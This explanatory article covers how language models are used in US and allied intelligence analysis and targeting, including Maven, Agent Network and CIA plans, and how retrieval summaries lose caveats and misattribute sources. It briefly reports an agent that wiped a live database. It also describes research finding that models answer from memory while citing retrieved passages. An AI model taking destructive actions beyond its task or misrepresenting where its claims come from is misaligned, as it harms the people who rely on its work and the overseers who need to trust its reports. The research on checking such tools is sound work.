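# Oversight of Language Models Used in Intelligence Analysis and Targeting

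## How intelligence reports and target lists are made

Intelligence agencies and armed forces now use language models to search, summarise and draft from intelligence reports, and to help propose and rank targets. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Oversight here means making sure the software's output is good enough for the way people use it, by testing the software, checking its output, rejecting that output when necessary, and finding out afterwards what went wrong. Most of this oversight happens within two procedures that are much older than the software, one for combining scattered reports into a written assessment for a political leader or a general, and one for adding a building, a vehicle or a person to the list of targets a force may strike. The public record of both procedures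 is fullest for the United States.

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to know whether the enemy keeps missiles near a certain port, and suspicion falls on a warehouse at the edge of the town.

### From a question to an assessment

The commander's question goes first to the collectors: officers who run human sources, and agencies that intercept communications or take pictures from satellites and aircraft. They send back raw reporting, single items that nobody has yet weighed against the rest. Three items arrive about the warehouse. A human source passes on a lorry driver's account that long crates came in at night twice in March. A satellite image shows two covered trailers in the yard, long enough to hold missiles or steel pipe. An allied service states without qualification that the building holds missiles. It doesn't name its source, who is the same driver. Analysts call this circular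 reporting, where several reports seem to confirm one another but go back to a single source.

Many services grade human reporting with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of each item. The scales are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour. An F or a 6 means that reliability or credibility can't be judged, not that it is low. The driver's story might get a C3, for a fairly reliable source and a possibly true report.

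An all-source analyst, who combines every kind of reporting, then takes over. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study by an American policy group and an Australian partner, divides her work into sorting new information, research, planning a paper, drafting it, checking it and dealing with the people who asked for it. When sorting, she compares each new item with what she already believes, and sometimes has to give more or less weight to something that came in months ago. Practitioners at SCSP's workshops warned against software that screens out all but the most relevant items, since analysts build their expertise partly by reading the marginal ones.

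She must also separate what the reports contain from her interpretation of them. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy run red lights, drive the wrong way up a one-way street and stop at the roadside. These are observations, but saying that he drove "evasively" is a judgment, and a reader given only that word can't consider whether he was simply lost. Similarly, the presence of trailers in the warehouse file is an observation, but calling them "missile trailers" would be a judgment.

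Colleagues who cover related subjects, often in other agencies, then review the draft, followed by one or more layers of editors and managers. The final paper, known as finished intelligence, presents the view of the agency or the whole intelligence community rather than the author's own. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), US law requires finished intelligence to be timely, objective, free of political considerations and based on all available sources.

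Finished intelligence has its own vocabulary for doubt. Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, analysts choose from a fixed set of terms, each with a range of percentages behind it:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
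| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the probability she assigns to an event. Confidence depends on how good the sources are, how many of them are independent, and how much she had to assume. A research note from NIU, the intelligence community's university, illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this. But it makes no sense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty.

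The warehouse assessment might then read: "The warehouse probably stores missiles. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one driver's account and on an image that does not show the interior." A reader who remembers only that the warehouse stores missiles has missed how likely this is and why the analysts have low confidence in the judgment.

### From an assessment to a strike

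In American doctrine, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for action. NATO's definition is wider, so the United States has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. The reservation is printed in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) and their broader *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) set out the American procedure in detail. The steps below are for deliberate targeting, in which staffs plan a strike ahead of time.

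| Step | What happens to the warehouse | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Someone proposes the building for study, and analysts fill an electronic folder with its location, function and sources | Any command, service or supporting agency |
| Review | Reviewers decide whether the folder is complete enough to make the building a candidate target | The joint force's quality controllers |
| Vetting | Agencies vote on whether the folder describes the building correctly | CIA, DIA, NGA and NSA, with others by invitation |
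| Validation | An officer decides whether the candidate is lawful and fits the commander's guidance | The commander or a delegated general or admiral, with a legal adviser's recommendation |
| Listing | The building goes on the target list, or on a restricted list with conditions | The validating officer and the list manager |
| Nomination | Part of the force asks to strike it in a given period | Component commands and task forces |
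| Approval | A board ranks the nominations, and the commander approves the final list | The targeting board and the joint force commander |
| Strike | Planners match weapons to the building and estimate the harm to its surroundings; a unit carries out the mission | Component commanders and their units |
| Damage assessment | Staff establish what the strike did and whether to repeat it | Components and the intelligence staff |

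The folder must contain the evidence. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of having to show that a building is an insurgents' weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the 2016 manual's warning, printed in bold, that carelessness at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

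In vetting, people outside the command review the evidence. The four standing participants are the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, and the National Security Agency, which handles intercepts. Each compares the folder with its own intelligence and gives one of four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. Whether a strike would be wise or lawful is decided separately, during validation. An agency with no expertise or reporting on the building abstains and must state the reason. If an agency never answers, the command may not record an abstention, and the validating officer must be told.

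For the warehouse, the imagery agency could concur based on the trailers, and the NSA could abstain. The CIA might concur based on the driver's account, and the DIA based on the ally's report. Two of the three votes to concur would then depend on the same source, the driver. Sourcing is one of the nine elements that the agencies examine, so someone may notice this if the folder still shows where each report came from.

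The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the agencies ten working days for a routine answer and 48 hours for an expedited one. They suggest about twenty candidate targets per session so that the agencies can review them properly. Software that proposes targets faster doesn't increase the number the agencies can review. A command with two hundred new candidates has to wait, press the agencies to work faster, or proceed without their review.

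The 2016 manual lets commanders skip vetting but advises against it because of the risk they would take on. In the 2018 joint publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting optional and reserved it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, reasoning that vetting every target would exhaust the agencies. The warehouse would qualify on both counts, but it would be vetted only if someone on the staff first recognised the risk. Even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable, the commander keeps the authority to strike.

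A target must be validated twice, first for planning and again, nearer the time, for engagement. Because the evidence ages in between, each command limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. If the intelligence exceeds that limit, the target comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. Hospitals, schools and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list, but a place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

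Planning and coordinating air strikes takes about 72 hours, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, think AI tools could shorten considerably. Dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during operations, is already faster and usually happens within the current 24 hours. If the trailers leave the yard at dusk, the staff must find them, identify them and decide what to do in the time remaining.

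These steps may have changed. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. Amoussou relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. How the new doctrine handles vetting and validation is unconfirmed.

### What a language model does with a report

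A language model processes text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It computes the probability of every possible next piece from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts real text well, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model does not look up statements at any point in this process. Its information about ports and missiles is stored in the same numbers as its grammar, with no record of where the information came from.

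SCSP concluded in 2024 that a system built to predict sequences can produce plausible statements that have no basis. These fabrications are often called hallucinations. Models have become far more capable since then, but their fluency is still no evidence of accuracy. A person who writes smoothly and in detail about a port has usually read something about it, so readers have learned to take good prose as a mild sign of knowledge. A model writes equally well whether or not its statements have a basis. "Imagery from March shows missile crates at the loading dock" is clear, specific and typical of what analysts write, but in the warehouse case it is false, since the image shows two covered trailers and no crates.

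With retrieval, the software first searches a store of documents and gives the model those that seem relevant to answer from. SCSP credits the method with better answers and fewer wrong inferences, and the analyst can check an answer by following a citation back to the report. But the search may miss a business record that lists the building as a pipe merchant's, or it may return both the driver's report and the ally's report as if there were two witnesses. The model can also misstate a document it has been given.

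An agent is a language model that takes several steps by itself, such as searching databases and calling other software. Asked about the warehouse, an agent might query the imagery archive, find the trailers, look up the length of a known missile, run a measuring tool and write up the match. Each step depends on the one before. An analyst who reads only the write-up cannot tell whether the agent skipped a search, such as one for pipe merchants. To find out, she needs a log of the steps and time to read it.

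### Where the person stands

These programs don't fire weapons themselves but are parts of decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, such a system takes in data of all kinds, generates insights suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems.

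Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These definitions leave out most of the steps that the warehouse has gone through. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that AI already automates or advises on parts of the process before and after a weapon is fired, and that it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued one.

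Officials usually answer worries about this by promising that a human will stay "in the loop". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the same post he praised AI tools for cutting work of hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither specifies what the human does in those seconds. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

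Even for weapons, people use "human in the loop" loosely. A human "in" the loop must approve each engagement, while a human "on" the loop watches and can intervene. Just Security found people using such terms interchangeably, some to describe what a machine can do and others to describe what policy lets it do. The maker of the Altius drone marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every engagement. The Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition, and the United States has defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

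The phrase "human in the loop" is even less informative for decision support, where a person makes the decision by definition. In the warehouse example, the loop includes an analyst, four agencies, a lawyer and a commander. The analyst may have read the driver's report, while the commander may have seen only one line on a list. A description of oversight therefore has to specify who reviews what, how much time they have and what power they have to refuse.

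The timing of oversight also matters. Approval before use is the decision that a system may do a certain job, for instance that analysts may use a given model to summarise human-source reports, and it should be based on tests. Checking during use concerns a particular output, as when the analyst opens the cited report, an agency votes on the folder or the lawyer asks what else is in the building. The commander's signature on the target list is also a check during use, although officers call it approval, because he is approving the strike, not the software. Review afterwards includes damage assessment, audits and investigations. If the warehouse held only pipe, investigators will want to know whether the driver lied, the analyst misjudged or a summary dropped the word "probably", and they can find out only if somebody kept the reports, the drafts and the model's output.

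## Where language models are used in this work

The fullest public record of language models in intelligence and targeting concerns the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It is the US military's main software for combining intelligence data and managing targets. Even that record comes mostly from Pentagon officials, Palantir, or reporters citing unnamed sources. The CIA has described its tools only in outline, and allied governments have published less.

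### The parts of the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video that nobody had time to watch. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, is a live map that shows users what the military knows about an area and lets them act on it. CSIS, a Washington research institute that reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, reports in its guide *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, adds troop records and supply data.

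Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Since October, authorised Marines at every level have been able to get an account.

Only some of this software is AI, and only part of the AI consists of language models. Forecast International argued in *AI in Iran* (2026) that "AI targeting system" is the wrong way to think of Maven, and the U.S. Marine Corps officially describes it as a data integration platform. Its main functions divide as follows:

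| Function | Kind of software | What goes in | What comes out | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Image recognition | Satellite images, drone video | Labelled boxes around possible targets | Confirms or corrects the labels |
| Common map | Database | Detections, radar, intercepts, documents, positions of friendly forces | One view of the area | Chooses what to examine |
| Target management | Database and workflow rules | Proposed targets and the intelligence on them | A shared record of each target | Adds evidence and takes the target through the procedure |
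| Weapon matching | Ranking algorithm | The target's location and the forces available | A ranked list of ways to strike it | Picks one and orders the strike |
| Text tools | Language model | Reports, detections, a user's question | Answers, summaries, possible courses of action | Reads the text and decides whether to check it |

The hypothetical warehouse would pass through most of these functions. An image-recognition model finds two long vehicles in the satellite image of the yard, and a yellow box appears around them on the analyst's screen. She checks the image and accepts or rejects the label. The map then shows the vehicles alongside the command's other information about the port. Before Maven, she might have had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-management software, describes a shared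 workspace with controlled access, where staff gather the intelligence and identify the target. If the commander decides to strike, the ranking algorithm compares aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. CSIS does not count this ranking among the language-model functions, and calculating distance and fuel doesn't require a language model.

Language models came into Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The documentation that CSIS reviewed describes several tools. With Maven Threads, users upload documents and have a model analyse them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that call a language model. Another tool helps staff work through the rules on which intelligence they may release to foreign partners.

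A Pentagon spokesperson said in May 2026, in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that Maven can sift through vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from image recognition and look for patterns over time. For example, an analyst could ask in ordinary English for all reporting on a port since March and get back a paragraph about crates, trailers and an allied report. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that such plain-language questions have opened Maven to a far wider range of users.

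These outputs are harder to check than a yellow box on an image. An analyst sees the box and the image together, but a summary replaces the reports on her screen. Tools that users build themselves add a further difficulty, because a function that one unit made last week did not exist when the Pentagon tested Maven.

A person still makes the decision to strike, but much of what happens before and after it can be automated. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. She understood from them that a force could automate parts of the software to the point where a human operator approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

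### Which models, and what they did in Iran

Usage rose sharply during the 38-day air campaign against Iran in early 2026. The Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven grew by 89 percent from one month to the next, and that daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put daily use on the top-secret network alone at nearly two billion tokens, or as many as six million pages. These token counts combine what the models read with what they wrote, so they don't show how much output people had to check.

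Sources disagree about what the models did with all this text. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's model, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Washington Post for the stronger claim that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, mentions reports that AI also evaluated whether strikes were legal. Forecast International, however, thinks it is a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of target selection.

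Some of the disagreement may come from loose wording. "Target identification" could mean summarising ten reports about a warehouse or concluding that the warehouse is a missile store. The Pentagon could clear this up, but it declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the campaign.

It is also unclear which model was used. Stanley's figure for the top-secret network comes from a court filing in which he credited Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, with helping US forces strike targets in the first four days of the war. But CBS News reported in March that Claude was the only large model that had operated on the Pentagon's classified systems, and CSIS also names Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions until then. C4ISRNET (2026) noted that Stanley did not explain how operators had used Grok. He also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the government was trying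 to get a pollution lawsuit against the power plant that supplies Grok's data centres dismissed.

Maven has since stopped using Claude, after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools at the start of October. Later that month, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had not affected operations, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon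 has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

Michael was passing on users' impressions, and neither speed nor popularity shows whether a summary is right. The change of model also affects checking, because an analyst who has learned where Claude tended to go wrong must learn its successor's errors from scratch, even if the map and menus stay the same.

Staff also use general chatbots outside Maven. The Pentagon's main portal for these, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini and has added models from OpenAI and xAI. One official told Vincent that team members must run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools spread through office and operational systems, they become normal, and speed may leave less room for human consideration. However, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that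 fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI in June, and that the quality of the resulting work was still unclear.

### Agents that search for targets

On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Work in Maven's text tools usually starts with a user's question. Agent Network's agents are instead supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. MeriTalk, a government technology news site,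 lists operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making among the uses.

The department stressed that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It did not define "option". If the agents notice the two trailers, an option might be a suggestion to send a drone for a closer look, or a proposal to strike the warehouse with a particular aircraft at nine o'clock. The strike proposal would present the commander with a combination of several judgments that analysts, agencies and lawyers normally make one at a time. The department has not publicly explained how the agents' options would fit with vetting, for which the agencies have 48 hours even in expedited cases.

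Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a 2025 argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, that bears on whether agents can do this reliably. Sikka argued that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must make errors on any task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. The limit is real but less severe than it sounds, because an agent can use more tokens on a harder task or hand a calculation to ordinary software.

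Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, is impressed by their abilities but worries about control. He told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also pointed to a company whose agent had wiped a live database. He sees the danger as a confident agent with no log and no person responsible for its decisions. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme described enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but admitted that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

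Whether any commander uses Agent Network yet is unconfirmed. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects whose first demonstrations were due in July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement on the projects' status.

### The CIA's coworkers

The CIA's plans centre on written analysis. In a speech on April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* calls the speech a rare public glimpse of the agency's use of AI. Ellis did not identify the report's subject or the model that produced it, and it is unconfirmed who checked the text or whether anyone outside the agency has read it. The number of projects that involve language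 models is not public either.

Ellis said that over the next few years analysts will get AI "coworkers" inside the software they already use. The coworkers would use new reporting and analysts' drafts to flag trends, sort material for review, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for sound analysis. Analysts would review the output, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that humans would remain part of the process. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

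Ellis promised that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That promise is easier to believe for checking a draft against the standards, which resembles editing, than for some other tasks. A model could flag that the warehouse paper gives a probability but no level of confidence, and the analyst could see at once whether the criticism was fair.

Key judgments are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and busy readers may read nothing else. Whoever drafts one has to choose how likely the claim is, such as whether a warehouse "probably" stores missiles or there is a "roughly even chance" that it does. If a language model makes that choice first, the analyst's task changes from weighing the evidence to deciding whether she objects to a sentence that already sounds finished.

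### Allied systems

NATO has used its own version of Maven since 2025 for battlefield awareness, logistics and finding targets, according to *Palantir*, from the German news site heise online. NATO includes language models among the system's AI applications, but it is unconfirmed which of these tasks they perform and what NATO staff must check. Heise online also reports a British partnership with Palantir, worth up to £1.5 billion, that covers AI for decision-making and targeting. The role of language models in the British work is also unconfirmed.

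Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, as Adamowski reported in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). More allies may follow. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Stanley describes work with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several other NATO and Asian partners, meant partly to help them avoid mistakes the Pentagon has already made.

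Israel's two best-known targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, are not known to be language models. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Gospel reportedly proposes buildings to strike. Neither task requires software that writes text. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one of the country's AI systems could generate around 100 targets a day. Producing targets quickly is therefore not evidence that a system uses a language model.

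### Claims of time saved

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Palantir did not announce its plan to bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so language models can have contributed little to this result. Tech Brew gives the same two numbers for the war in Iran, which suggests that the exercise result has been misreported as a wartime one.

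Other claims also concern the older parts of the system. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. According to Defense One, Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Shared databases and image recognition can explain both improvements.

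The main claim about language models is that they increased targeting speed fivefold. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS and Kane and Chaudhry give matching figures. This is a small case of circular reporting, because all three accounts go back to Manson, whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. CSIS traces the fivefold figure to a single unnamed official whom Manson quotes.

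It is also unclear what steps processing a target includes. They can hardly include full vetting by the agencies, since 5,000 targets would take 250 sessions at the suggested twenty targets per session. Manson warns that the work leading up to a commander's decision now moves so fast that it is becoming harder to verify.

Individual users also report saving time. One official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on the Pentagon's systems, where the official could not build agents.

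There is much less evidence on accuracy than on speed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rates. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley argued at a conference in May that people and machines could reduce errors by checking each other's work, but this is still an aim. The one study of outcomes, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined US strikes in Somalia during Maven's early years. It found no evidence that AI had reduced harm to civilians, which increased after AI was introduced. The strikes took place before Maven had language models, and the timing of the increase does not prove that the software caused it.

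## How summaries keep or lose their sources

An analyst asks a retrieval tool whether there are missiles in a warehouse and gets back three sentences, each with a numbered citation. The software has first cut up the reports, searched them, ranked the results and rewritten the best ones. Each step can drop something she needs to judge the claim. The agencies don't publish how their tools work at this level of detail, so the clearest example comes from a public contest. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how research groups built systems that answer broad questions from a large collection of web pages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied human assessors to grade the results.

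### From stored reports to a cited sentence

The software first splits every document into short passages, which can separate a claim from its caveat. If the driver's report describes the crates in the first paragraph and says he needs money in the fifth, a search may return only the first. Something similar happens with scientific papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated the main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section, where researchers put their doubts. The study covered one model and a small set of journals, but many intelligence reports also open with a short summary and put the doubts further down.

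Next, the software indexes the passages so it can find them again. One kind of index records which words matter in each passage. Another turns each passage into a list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The contest's standard system used both. Neither reliably captures when a report was written or how the collectors graded its source, unless the designers store these as separate fields. Without a date field, a report from March and one from three years ago may look equally good.

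Ranking comes third. The standard system took the thousand best passages from each index, merged the two lists, had language models reorder the result and kept the top hundred. It ranked passages by how well they matched the question, regardless of whether they were true. A business record that lists a pipe merchant at the warehouse's address doesn't mention missiles, so it may rank too low to be included. The analyst won't notice, because the summary doesn't mention documents that the search left out.

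Such omissions are common on broad questions. In the contest, no system's top hundred passages included more than 24 percent of those the assessors judged relevant, though some questions may have had well over a hundred relevant passages. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that AI research agents found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best agent found 21 percent of the cited papers, and none of the three newer agents in a retest found more than about 25 percent. A search for reports on one building should do better, but searches tend to miss dissenting reports that use different words.

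The software then gives the model the chosen passages, the question and some instructions. A template printed in *VeriCite* (2025) includes the number, title and text of each passage, but has no field for a date or a reliability grade. If an agency's tool used the same template, the C3 grade on the driver's report would be lost at this step, and instructing the model to be careful could not restore it.

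The model then condenses the passages and often changes words of probability. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports without changing their meaning. A sixth model compared the certainty of the two versions. Depending on the model, certainty shifted in 38 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 percent of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. People do this too, and earlier studies they cite found that around 30 percent of scientific findings become inflated on their way through the media.

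Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20 percent of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The exact rates are uncertain, because the human volunteers who checked the method often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. An intelligence claim also goes through several rewrites, from report to summary to draft to key judgment, and a small increase in certainty at each stage could turn "may hold missiles" into "holds missiles".

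Summaries may be especially likely to lose doubt that was expressed in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries lost many of the speakers' conversational signs of hesitation and added too few formal ones to make up for the loss. When the software selected passages instead of summarising them, the hedging did not change significantly. These findings may apply to human intelligence sources, since a driver telling his story to a case officer sounds more like a YouTube speaker than like a scientific paper.

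Condensing also merges sources. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, warned that a model's output may combine information of varying reliability in ways that analysts find hard to untangle. A summary that reads "Human and allied reporting indicates that the building holds missiles" makes the driver's hesitant story sound as certain as the ally's unqualified one.

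A summary that has lost such details can still look complete. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had models write daily situation reports on five disasters from social media posts, and compared 261 of them with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. On one cyclone, the best set of machine reports covered 15 expected kinds of information about as well as the professional reports did (0.827 against 0.821). But in all 12 comparisons across the five disasters, the machine reports were worse at giving the report's date, issuing organisation and authority. In the three main disasters, they also contained only 5 to 11 percent of the official figures published the same day. This was mostly due to the source material, since at most a fifth of the official figures appeared anywhere in the posts. Still, a reader who saw most of the expected topics covered would have had little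 reason to suspect that so many figures were missing.

Finally, the model attaches the citations. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to fit. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have answered from memory. Six open models did so for between 1 and 16 percent of the claims that could be tested this way, and the four larger ones cited a passage for at least 89 percent of these answers.

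The six models were small and fairly old, and the rates depended on how far the false date was from the true one. The problem still matters for intelligence work. A model might repeat a claim from an old news story about missiles at the port, but cite the ally's report instead and never mention the story. The analyst opens the report, finds the same claim, and wrongly concludes that she has traced it to its source.

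### Four faults

These losses produce four different faults in the finished summary. A reader who looks only for invented statements will miss the other three.

| Fault | Example from the warehouse | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "A guard confirmed the delivery", when no report mentions a guard | Looking for any report that supports the sentence |
| Unsupported citation | "Crates arrived twice in March", citing the satellite image instead of the driver's report | Opening the cited report |
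| Misleading selection | "A driver saw long crates arrive at night", with no mention of the pipe merchant | Searching for evidence against the claim |
| Circular reporting | "Two services independently report missiles", when both rely on the driver | Tracing each report to its origin |

Ordinary software can prevent invented references by rejecting any citation number that does not match a retrieved document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this problem from that of a real source that does not support the sentence citing it. The second problem is harder to automate because a person or model has to read both texts and compare them. Even a perfect comparison would not catch misleading selection, because the driver's report does support the sentence about the driver.

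### How often citations hold up

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support a summary. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose a summary of the warehouse file contains four statements and five citations. The first statement has two citations, and both support it. The second also has two, but one supports it fully and the other is irrelevant. The third has one citation, which doesn't support it, and the fourth has none. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60 percent. Low recall means the analyst gets claims she can't trace, and low precision means she wastes time reading reports that don't help.

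Most of the recent figures concern precision. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used 130 research questions to test 14 models with web search, and had another model check each cited fact against the cited page. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations that three open models attached to biomedical answers. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports how NIST's assessors graded several variants of one system in the 2025 contest.

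| Test | Who judged | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 commercial models | A language model | 39–77% |
| Onweller and colleagues, three open models | A language model | 24–51% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | A language model | 37% full support, 47% partial |
| *Insider Knowledge* | People | 59–80%, with half credit for partial support |

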